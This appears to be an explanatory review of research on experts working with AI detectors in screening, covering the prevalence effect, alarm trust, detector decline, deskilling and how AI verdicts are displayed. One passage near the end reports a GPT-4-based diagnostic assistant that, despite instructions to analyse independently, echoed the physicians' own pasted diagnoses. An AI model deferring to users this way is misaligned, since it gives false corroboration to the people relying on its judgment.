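People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In the original experiments, which Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues published in 2005, untrained people looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that such experiments need many trials to include even a few rare targets, and the 2005 work included 2,000 trials at 2% prevalence. People missed more targets and raised fewer false alarms at 2% prevalence than at 50%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a fourfold rise in the miss rate when prevalence in an artificial baggage task fell from 50% to 1%.

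When hits and false alarms both fall, this suggests a stricter criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a very large shift in criterion between medium and low prevalence (g = −1.80), but no reliable change in d′. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The shift was much larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because a long run of confirmed "no" answers teaches them how rare targets are. Experts seldom get such feedback, so laboratory experiments may exaggerate the effect. Smaller studies also tended to find larger shifts, which suggests that some weaker results were never published.

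Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, argue that prevalence separately affects people's criterion for calling a suspicious object a target and how long they search before deciding that there is nothing to find. A screener can miss a knife because a strict criterion leads them to decide that it is probably a pen, or because they stop searching before they see it. In one experiment, prevalence rose and fell gradually over 1,000 trials, and both the criterion and the time people took to say "no" changed with it. In another, 98% of the bags contained a target, and people raised more false alarms and took much longer to give the rare "no", but they didn't rush their frequent "yes" answers. The prevalence effect is therefore not just a habit of giving the common answer too fast.

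Hit rates and false alarm rates cannot separate the two causes, because someone who inspects fewer objects will find fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms. An unchanged d′ does not rule out a worse search either. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, explains that in baggage X-rays the evidence seems to vary more for targets than for harmless objects, contrary to the usual assumption that it varies equally for both. A stricter criterion alone would then raise the calculated d′, which could hide the effect of a worse search.

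*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier eye-tracking studies, people often missed rare targets because they never looked directly at them, and were also more likely to reject the ones they did look at.

Dewis and colleagues propose mind wandering as a further cause of the prevalence effect. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of the displays, and regularly asked them whether their minds had been on the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for the majority of the effect. It can't be the only cause, though, because people whose minds had wandered took longer to answer "no", whereas low prevalence makes people answer "no" sooner. The experimenters also gave no feedback, which probably kept the shift in criterion small and so increased the share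 of the effect that mind wandering accounted for.

### Tests with professionals

In the best test with professionals, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread the cases over nine months so that prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists, who had agreed to take part but did not know which cases were planted, missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a single session and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic.

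The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance. Taken at face value, these rates give a criterion of +0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the session. They also give a higher d′ in the session (1.8, against 1.4 in the clinic), so a shift in criterion may not explain everything. Radiologists may search more thoroughly when half of the images show cancer, or just when they know they are in an experiment. The mammograms also came with marks from older detection software, but these marks evidently did not remove the effect.

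*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* suggests that low prevalence might cause half of all misses in screening. The evidence is weak for such a large claim, because it comes from 50 fairly subtle cancers and a comparison between a clinic and a laboratory.

Researchers have found similar effects among specialists who read cervical cancer tests and among newly trained airport screeners. The screeners examined five sets of bags, and weapons were rare in all but the fourth. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that they did better on the fourth set and that the improvement carried over into the fifth.

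Airports already raise prevalence artificially by adding images of fictional weapons to the scans of 1% to 4% of real bags. This also lets them measure how many threats each screener finds. The idea has not transferred well to breast screening, where *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases was no better than having two people screen every case.

Raising the overall prevalence of targets may not help people find the unusual ones. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study of a baggage-screening game with 78 banned items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. Radiologists face the same problem, because any particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer than cancer itself.

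### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

Meyer's distinction between compliance (acting on alarms) and reliance (trusting silence) helps predict how a detector's setting affects its users. If designers set the detector to miss few targets, its frequent false alarms reduce compliance. People answer alarms late or not at all, but they can safely do other work while the detector is quiet. Frequent misses reduce reliance, so people have to keep checking cases without alarms themselves, and their other work suffers.

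Wickens and Colcombe tested these predictions with student pilots, who used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a box while a small display showed nearby aircraft. An alert warned them when another plane was likely to come within three miles. In the first experiment, the alert produced equal numbers of misses and false alarms, with a hit rate of 78% and a false alarm rate of 29%. In the second, it produced four false alarms for every miss, with a hit rate of 91% and a false alarm rate of 47%. As predicted, the pilots complied less with the second alert. But they did better at the joystick task and judged conflicts more accurately, and Wickens and Colcombe concluded that a high false alarm rate can be justified.

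That conclusion may not hold when targets are rare. More than half of the aircraft in these experiments were on course for a conflict, so even the second alert's alarms were correct 72% of the time. With only 60 targets in 10,000 cases, the same alert would raise almost 4,700 false alarms, and about 1% of its alarms would be correct. Pilots who tolerated the alert in the experiment might well switch it off under those conditions.

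### Crying wolf at the airport

People who ignore alarms after too many false ones show what psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, looked for it among 122 airport screeners, who worked with one of three simulated explosives detectors. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation security research centre, gives the results:

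| Detector | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Alarms that were right | Alarms that screeners acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Standard, but active for only a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The last two columns match closely, but they would also match if screeners were perfect, acting on every true alarm and dismissing every false one. The match therefore doesn't show that screeners ignored alarms they should have acted on. With the standard detector, however, they did dismiss about half of the true alarms for bare explosives, which have no wires or detonator and often look like harmless organic material. They also dismissed most of the false alarms, and acted on true alarms more often than on false ones, so they were not choosing at random.

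Alarm fatigue is a broader term for people responding less as alarms accumulate, and it is often blamed on the number of alarms. The table allows a rough test of that explanation. Alarms from the first and third detectors were equally likely to be right, but the first detector raised about four times as many, and screeners acted on nearly the same share of each detector's alarms. Predictive value seems to have mattered much more than the number of alarms. But this was a single test, and it can't show how thousands of alarms over several months affect someone.

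Whether it is sensible to dismiss alarms depends partly on how often they are right. In another experiment by the same researchers, professional screeners looked for bombs hidden in laptops and other electronic devices (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022, *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*). The detector marked 12 of the 16 bombs and 34 harmless images, so about a quarter of its alarms were right.

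When the devices lay on separate trays, screeners acted on 58% of the true alarms and 13% of the false ones. When the devices were inside bags, they acted on 46% and 8%. Both pairs give a d′ of about 1.3 for telling true alarms from false, so the screeners with the packed bags seem to have acted on fewer true alarms mainly because they used a stricter criterion. Their rates were almost exactly those of an ideal screener with the same d′ who considered a missed bomb and a needless search equally bad (about 44% and 7%).

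The screeners presumably didn't think a needless search was as bad as a missed bomb. But a screener who stops too many harmless bags will see every day that this delays passengers, whereas most screeners never see a real bomb. If a missed bomb is 100 times as bad as a needless search, the ideal screener in this experiment would send practically every marked bag for a further search. CASRA recommends the same thing on practical grounds whenever fewer than half of a detector's alarms are right, either through clear instructions to screeners or automatically. Airports could apparently search 5% of bags this way without extra staff, but not 20%.

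Airport screeners have even more reason to disbelieve alarms than the participants in these experiments did. The rates in the table imply that 8% or 9% of the test bags contained explosives. At airports the figure is 1% to 2%, even counting the projected images and the tests in which people try to smuggle fake bombs through. At that prevalence, only 4% to 8% of the standard detector's alarms would be right.

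Screeners in the 2022 experiment also missed many of the bombs that the detector had failed to mark, 60% of those on trays and 82% of those in bags. Huegli and colleagues attribute this to over-reliance on the detector. That may be partly right, but the bombs were also hard to see, since screeners dismissed the detector's alarms for 42% of the bombs it marked on trays and 54% of those it marked in bags.

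### Queues that a detector has sorted

Triage changes how common targets are in the cases an expert reads. If the detector in the 10,000-case example sorts the cases into two queues, one contains 551 cases, about 10% of which have a target. The other contains 9,449 cases, and an expert who reads 100 of them a day will encounter a target about once every 16 working days. In the milder form of triage, radiologists still read this second queue.

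The prevalence effect should make experts more willing to flag cases in the first queue and less willing in the second. The ideal criterion for flagging a case moves in the same directions, so triage may correct some of the misses that low prevalence causes. But triage also makes expert reading of the second queue a weak safeguard against the detector's misses.

The Swedish mammogram experiment gives some idea of how far the criterion might move. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues took images from ordinary screening several years earlier and compared the original decisions with those their own radiologists made in a set where half of the women had cancer. The figures below are for final decisions, after two radiologists had discussed every flagged case.

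| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 2% | 2.43 | +0.93 |
| Experiment, without software | 81% | 33% | 1.33 | −0.22 |
| Experiment, with software | 75% | 14% | 1.75 | +0.20 |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that their radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was and unconsciously became more willing to flag it. The change in criterion fits this explanation, but the large drop in d′ does not, because prevalence normally has little effect on d′. The original radiologists could see earlier images, biopsy histories and reported symptoms. The way the researchers identified cancers also favoured them, because a woman they recalled was more likely to be diagnosed within two years. The radiologists in the experiment could recall healthy women without harming them. They also received no feedback, which usually weakens the prevalence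 effect. The comparison therefore probably overstates how far triage alone would move the criterion.

The radiologists moved towards the software's stricter criterion, a threshold of 40. The researchers had chosen it because it matched the average radiologist's false alarm rate in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. The best threshold is much lower when half of the women have cancer. The radiologists dropped 168 flags when they had the software, and 161 of these were for findings they had rated 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion. These are the borderline cases that a modest shift in criterion would affect. The radiologists also took an average of 13 seconds to decide instead of 21, so they may have searched less as well, although they were seeing the images for the second time.

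If a hospital sorts mammograms by score and also displays the score beside each image, radiologists may count the score twice, the kind of double-counting found with chest X-rays. They may become more willing to flag a case because cancer is common in the high-score queue, and more willing again because the score is high, although the high score is the reason the case is in that queue. Researchers could test this by having radiologists read the same images with the same scores in both a sorted and an unsorted list.

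## How experts respond when a detector gets worse, and what long use does to skill

Experts get used to a detector's accuracy, but that accuracy can fall when a hospital buys new scanners or starts seeing different patients, or when forgers switch to methods that are new to the detector. The experts then have to notice the decline from the cases in front of them.

The detector in the screening example finds 54 of the 60 targets in 10,000 cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other cases. If its hit rate falls from 90% to 60%, it misses 24 targets instead of 6, but the number of alarms falls only from 551 to 533, because 497 of the 551 were false. An expert who reads 100 cases a day would see an average of 5.3 alarms a day instead of 5.5. A rise in false alarms is much easier to notice, since doubling the false alarm rate would increase the number of alarms from 551 to 1,048.

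People may not discover the extra misses for a year or two, if ever. Sánchez cites a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals were already using the system, but routine use had not revealed its poor performance before independent researchers measured its AUC at only 0.63.

Experts could also notice a decline because they disagree with the detector more often. The expert in the earlier example, who is right 84% of the time, disagrees with a 93% accurate detector in 21% of cases. If the detector's accuracy drops to 60%, they will disagree in 43%. For an expert who is right only 60% of the time, the same drop raises disagreement from 41% to 48%, which is easy to miss. Less accurate experts, who most need the detector, are therefore the least able to tell that it has got worse. Even a skilled expert has to form their own opinion to compare with the detector's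 verdict, and if they trust that verdict, it can influence how they read the evidence.

A good record also hides recent errors. If a detector was right in 180 of its first 200 cases but only 12 of the next 20, its overall accuracy is still 87%. Someone who knew the true answers and counted the last 20 cases separately would see the problem at once, because a detector that is right 90% of the time makes eight or more errors in only about one of every 2,400 sets of 20 cases. An expert who isn't counting can dismiss each error as an unusually hard case.

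### Feedback that physicians did not learn from

Even immediate feedback may not correct a false belief about an AI. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The 105 physicians learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered.

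They gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, averaging 70 for "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the rest. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates.

The physicians' own choices made the labels look accurate. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, because more of the "highly sensitive" group received the drug. A physician could discover the mistake only by comparing patients who had received the same treatment. Biopsy decisions can mislead a detector's users in a similar way. If doctors order biopsies mainly for the cases it flags, most of the cancers they find will be ones it flagged, and its misses will go uncounted.

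This cannot be the whole explanation, though. In a second experiment with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 68 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the others. They may have been counting the treated patients who recovered, which would have been about 16 with the "highly sensitive" label and 8 without it.

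Because the disease and drug were invented, the physicians could not use medical knowledge to check the labels, and Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable at first. The labels were also wrong from the start, so the experiments show how hard it is to learn that an AI is unreliable. They do not show whether physicians notice when a good AI gets worse.

### A detector that failed in stages

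*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026, tested how physicians respond when an AI becomes less reliable. According to Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58% by the last stage. Only six (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse, and only 18 (37.5%) said so when asked directly.

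The AI was always wrong in the last stage, so every correct answer contradicted it. The physicians therefore rejected its answers more often than not, yet most did not report that it had deteriorated. Experts can apparently overrule a detector in individual cases without revising their opinion of it.

How much of the drop in accuracy the physicians could have avoided depends on how well they would have classified the same sounds on their own. In the last stage, the researchers also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues, which gave the physicians an extra sign that something was wrong but may also have made the cases harder.

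One group of physicians had to form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, a common proposal for reducing over-reliance. In the last stage they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. This is some evidence against the proposal, since people who judge first should be better placed to notice that they disagree with the AI more often. But the study had only 48 physicians, so the 13-point gap may partly reflect who happened to be in each group.

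The experiment tested a single skill, and 38% of the participants were still in training. The AI also failed far more abruptly than most real systems do. A slow decline would probably be harder to notice, but a detector that is always wrong does more damage than one that has become slightly worse. The researchers describe their results as initial evidence.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Experts can make up for a failing detector only if they can still do the work without it. Long use might weaken that ability by depriving them of practice. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to a medical journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish this gradual change from automation bias. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. In a colonoscopy,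 for example, an endoscopist inspecting the bowel with a camera might spend less effort watching each frame for growths and more on exposing every fold of the bowel wall. Van de Sande and colleagues think this shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading.

The letter responded to *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), the best-known evidence that using a detector can make experts worse at working without it. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. As part of a larger trial, the software was then on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before the software was introduced with those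 done without AI in about the three months after, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the software arrived. They measured the share of colonoscopies that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

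The rate at which endoscopists found adenomas without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points, from 28.4% before the software arrived to 22.4% afterward (95% confidence interval for the fall, about 1.5 to 10.5 points). If the fall was real, it also complicates trials that compare AI with unaided colonoscopy. Judged by the later months alone, the software appeared to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but that is still lower than the unaided rate before it arrived.

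A change in the patients could also explain why detection was lower afterwards both with and without AI. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity to treat patients on their waiting lists. Total workload may have risen less than these figures suggest, since the diagnostic work partly replaced screening. But the waiting-list patients may have been more or less likely than earlier patients to have adenomas. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower detection, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

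Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones, may also have contributed. The centre with the highest initial detection rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 points. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

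Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The 19 endoscopists had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and they still did about half of their colonoscopies in the later period without AI. They probably had not forgotten how to recognise adenomas within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the endoscopists became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI, which would mean they made less effort, not that they lost skill. In a reply to letters about the study, the researchers called it hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials.

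### Later results from Norway and elsewhere

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without a detector, then with one, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies that found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 mm.

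| | Before | With the detector | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The detector helped the less experienced endoscopists while they used it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed clearly better or worse than before once the detector was removed. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on some days during the period when their unaided work was measured, so a temporary effect could show up in the Polish results but not in the Norwegian ones.

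The Norwegian results do not rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced group, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These endoscopists also gained nothing from the detector, so they may never have depended on it. The less experienced group had well over a year of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

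In a three-year observational study by Okumura and colleagues, endoscopists also maintained their unaided detection after a detector arrived, and those who already found many adenomas improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on that study, calls it a reassuring signal. But endoscopists may improve over three years even without a detector. The patients examined with and without AI also differed. Colonoscopies without AI found cancer in 1.8% of patients, compared with 0.7% with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, published in February 2026, the researchers attribute this gap mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients. They suggest that skills learned with the detector may have carried over to unaided work, but say they cannot separate this from the detector's direct effects.

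### When a detector teaches

A detector that points out what a beginner would have missed might train the beginner to see it unaided. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three endoscopists who had trained with a detector and three who had trained without one, using the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each did without AI after training. The detector-trained endoscopists found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others, and also found more sessile lesions, which are flatter and harder to see (12.5% against 7.1%). The detector was the same Olympus product that the four Polish centres had used.

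The comparison covers 6,000 patients but only six endoscopists, who were not randomly assigned to their training. Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier work in which trainees' adenoma detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so three trainees could easily outperform three others by five points for reasons unrelated to AI. The detector-trained group also spent about a minute longer on inspection, although inspection times were missing for 38% of patients. If the difference is real, training with the detector may have taught them to look more slowly as well as what an adenoma looks like.

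Controlled studies in radiology have tested whether people learn from a detector. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes one in which 12 trainees learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who trained with a detector scored an average of 52, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* compares two other studies, in which training with AI helped medical students recognise hip fractures but made no significant difference to their reading of chest X-rays. The chest X-ray students used a less accurate algorithm and practised on 15 cases instead of 100. Learning from a detector probably requires both an accurate detector and plenty of practice, but these studies cannot show which mattered more. The participants were also trainees and students, so the results don't establish that experts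 with decades of practice learn from a detector in the same way.

### Separating learning, lost skill and reduced effort

Researchers who measure unaided performance only once after a detector arrives cannot tell lost skill from reduced effort. The two should look different under other conditions:

| | Unaided work while the detector is in use on other days | Unaided work months after its removal | Test on recorded cases with a full search enforced |
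|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Better | Still better | Better |
| Lost skill | Worse | Recovers only with practice | Worse |
| Reduced effort | Worse | Recovers quickly | Normal |

These comparisons need a control group, because experts also change with time and practice. Researchers could randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without a detector for several months, and test everyone on the same recorded colonoscopies before, during and after. Using the same recordings would remove differences between patients. Researchers could also measure inspection times and eye movements during ordinary unaided work to see whether the endoscopists were searching less. The number of endoscopists matters more than the number of patients, because thousands of colonoscopies by six people reveal little about endoscopists in general.

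Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each endoscopist works both with and without AI, in random order. This design would control well for differences between endoscopists. But if AI has a lasting effect on skill, endoscopists who use it first will carry that effect into their period without it. The trial would therefore also need a long break between the periods or a group that never uses AI.

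van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, to maintain unaided skills. That makes sense if the problem is lack of practice. The Polish endoscopists, however, were already working without AI on many days when their detection rate fell, so if the software was responsible, switching it off from time to time was not enough to prevent the effect.

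## When and how the detector's verdict is shown

Occasionally switching a detector off is a blunt way to protect an expert's own judgment. Designers can also leave the detector on and change when its verdict appears, what the verdict looks like, or which cases the expert decides.

### Before, during or after the search

The system can show the detector's verdict before the expert sees the case, as with the blue and orange dots, or together with the case, as with the Swedish mammograms. It can also withhold the verdict until the expert asks for it, to avoid distracting experts who don't want it, or until the expert has committed to an answer.

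*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) tested three of these arrangements in two experiments, each with 20 students who had no training in reading mammograms. In each session they judged 1,000 images, 100 of which contained a cancer. The simulated detector marked 60 of the cancers correctly with a red box, put the box in the wrong place on 20 other images with cancer, and drew no box on the remaining 20. It also drew a box on a quarter of the healthy images.

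In one session, the boxes appeared automatically with the image. In the other, the students first answered without boxes. In the first experiment, they then chose whether to see the boxes; in the second, they always saw them and confirmed or changed their answer.

| Compared with automatic boxes | Cancers missed | False alarm rate | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes on request | 32% instead of 26% | 17% instead of 30% | no clear difference | slightly more lenient |
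| Boxes after a first answer | 21% instead of 29% | no clear difference | no clear difference | slightly more lenient |

The students asked for the boxes on only 34% of images, and not reliably more often when there was a cancer. A detector on request is therefore of limited use as a safeguard, because people who have overlooked something don't know that they need help. (Some of these students were hardly trying. Kunar discarded 14% of the responses in this experiment, and many had come within a fifth of a second.)

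Kunar recommends showing the boxes after a first answer. The delay helped on images where the box was in the wrong place. When the box was correct, students who had already answered missed more cancers than those who saw it immediately (11% against 6%), perhaps because they didn't want to change their minds. Showing the boxes immediately might therefore be better if the detector rarely misplaces them.

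There are other reasons for caution. The students reported only whether there was a cancer, not where it was, so anyone who believed a misplaced box was still counted as finding the real cancer. The experiment also used only four different cancers, which Kunar pasted into healthy mammograms. The signal detection results don't fit the error rates well either, which Kunar calls puzzling. Fewer misses without more false alarms should produce a higher d′.

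Making people answer before they see the detector's verdict doesn't guarantee a full search. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people looked at less of an image if they knew prompts would follow.

### Making people think first

Answering first is one of several procedures that psychologists call cognitive forcing, which slow people down so that they think before accepting a suggestion. Checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine and aviation have the same purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three such procedures online with 199 people, who had to identify the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in a photographed meal and choose a replacement. Some answered before seeing an AI's suggestion, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait for it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient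 75% of the time.

| Share choosing the right ingredient | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| AI with a forcing procedure | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing procedure reduced the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48%. But overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people with the procedure were correct less often when the AI was right (about 67% of the time, against 72%). The paper describes the result as less over-reliance, but with or without the procedure, people on average relied on the AI too little. They were correct 42% of the time by themselves and would have reached 75% by copying the AI.

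Participants also rated the system as more complex when it used forcing procedures. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the procedures that best reduced over-reliance were often the ones people found most frustrating or cumbersome.

### Experts who answer first

Experts seem even less willing than students to revise an answer. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven of them saw the AI's results with the image, and eight saw the results only after recording a provisional diagnosis. The AI flagged a finding whenever its confidence reached 60%.

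The flags had less influence on the radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output. They reported 65% of the flagged findings, compared with 71% for those who saw the output immediately. An AI confidence of 61% is hardly different from 59%, but when the confidence crossed 60%, the chance that a radiologist would report the finding rose by 24 percentage points among those who saw the output immediately and by 11 points among those who answered first. The flags had almost no extra effect on findings that needed urgent treatment, so the radiologists may have been more careful with those.

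But the radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's results, which could have raised their accuracy by less than one percentage point. They ended at 90% accuracy (d′ of about 2.3), compared with 91% (about 2.4) for those who saw the AI's results immediately and 94% (about 2.5) for the AI alone. The difference between the two groups of radiologists could easily be chance, but those who answered first clearly made very little use of an AI that was more accurate than they were.

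Having radiologists answer first added no measurable time, as both groups averaged a little over three minutes per image. The radiologists who answered first found the AI less useful, which isn't surprising since they almost never acted on it.

When the detector is a language model, the expert can also influence its verdict. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who consulted it first scored 85%. Those who first worked alone scored 75%, then 82% after seeing its opinion. The difference between 85% and 82% could be chance. The second group had pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. It had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it evidently didn't.

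*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) reports that the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI was given them beforehand, and in 3% when it produced its list first. The AI's agreement was therefore poor evidence that a physician was right. A detector that receives only the image avoids this problem, but experts who answer before the detector still don't necessarily make better final decisions, as the heart-sound experiment with physicians also showed.

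### Scores and boxes

The people who judged dots and faces gained nothing from confidence scores, even though a graded verdict should let an expert defer to the detector when its confidence is high and search harder when it is low. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) compared two simpler displays in a simulated subway checkpoint. One showed only "Danger" and "Safe". The other added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for bags on which the system was less certain.

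With a system that was right 90% of the time, students reached a d′ of about 2.8 with two messages but 1.87 with four, well below the system's own 2.56. The four messages contained more information, so an ideal user would have done at least as well with them. However, each level of reliability had only six students, and students performed similarly with the two displays when the system was less reliable. Zhou also excluded one student for being less accurate than the system. Users in other experiments are often less accurate than the system, so the averages may be too favourable.

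A box shows the expert which part of the image led to the alarm, which makes the alarm quicker to check. But a misplaced box can draw attention away from a real target, as the airport screeners showed. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested boxes with six radiologists, but excluded one from the analysis who had seen through the cover story. The radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in each of four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided which patients needed a CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer.

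The radiologists believed they were evaluating several AI programs, but the researchers had chosen all the verdicts themselves. They made 12 of them wrong, calling four cancers normal and eight healthy patients abnormal. In some sessions, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that it would be deleted.

| | Misses when the AI wrongly said "normal" | False alarms when the AI wrongly said "abnormal" |
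|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong verdicts clearly misled these radiologists, while correct verdicts made them more accurate. The evidence for the two remedies is much weaker. Five radiologists each read four missed cancers per session, so the improvement with boxes amounts to two or three of 20 readings. False alarms fell by about two readings out of 40 when the result would be deleted. Both differences were statistically significant, but the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the images for the fourth time.

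It is also odd that boxes would reduce these misses, since the AI had called the four cancers normal and drawn no box on them. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort that they could spend on the unmarked ones, but practice could explain the reduction just as well.

The effect of keeping the result is easier to explain, because a radiologist who overrules an AI on the record and turns out to be wrong may have to defend that decision in court. Some of the radiologists in the aneurysm study described this pressure, and it was presumably weaker in an experiment with no real patients. But deleting the result would destroy the evidence a hospital needs to check how the detector and its radiologists are performing. A log outside the patient's file might preserve that evidence and put less pressure on the radiologist, depending on whether a court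 could demand the log.

### Explanations and warnings of uncertainty

If a detector shows the reason for its verdict, the expert might notice that the reason is bad and reject the verdict. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states, who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written case histories and chest X-rays. Some of the AI's predictions came from deliberately biased models. Half of the clinicians also saw which areas of the X-ray the AI had used.

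| Change from unaided accuracy of 73% | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased AI, the explanations recovered about two of the 11 lost points. That gain could be chance, although the margin of error also allows a benefit of up to seven points. Some of the explanations should have alerted clinicians to the bias, because they showed the AI using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. But a highlighted patch shows only where the AI found its evidence, so the clinician still has to work out which feature the AI used there and why it shouldn't matter.

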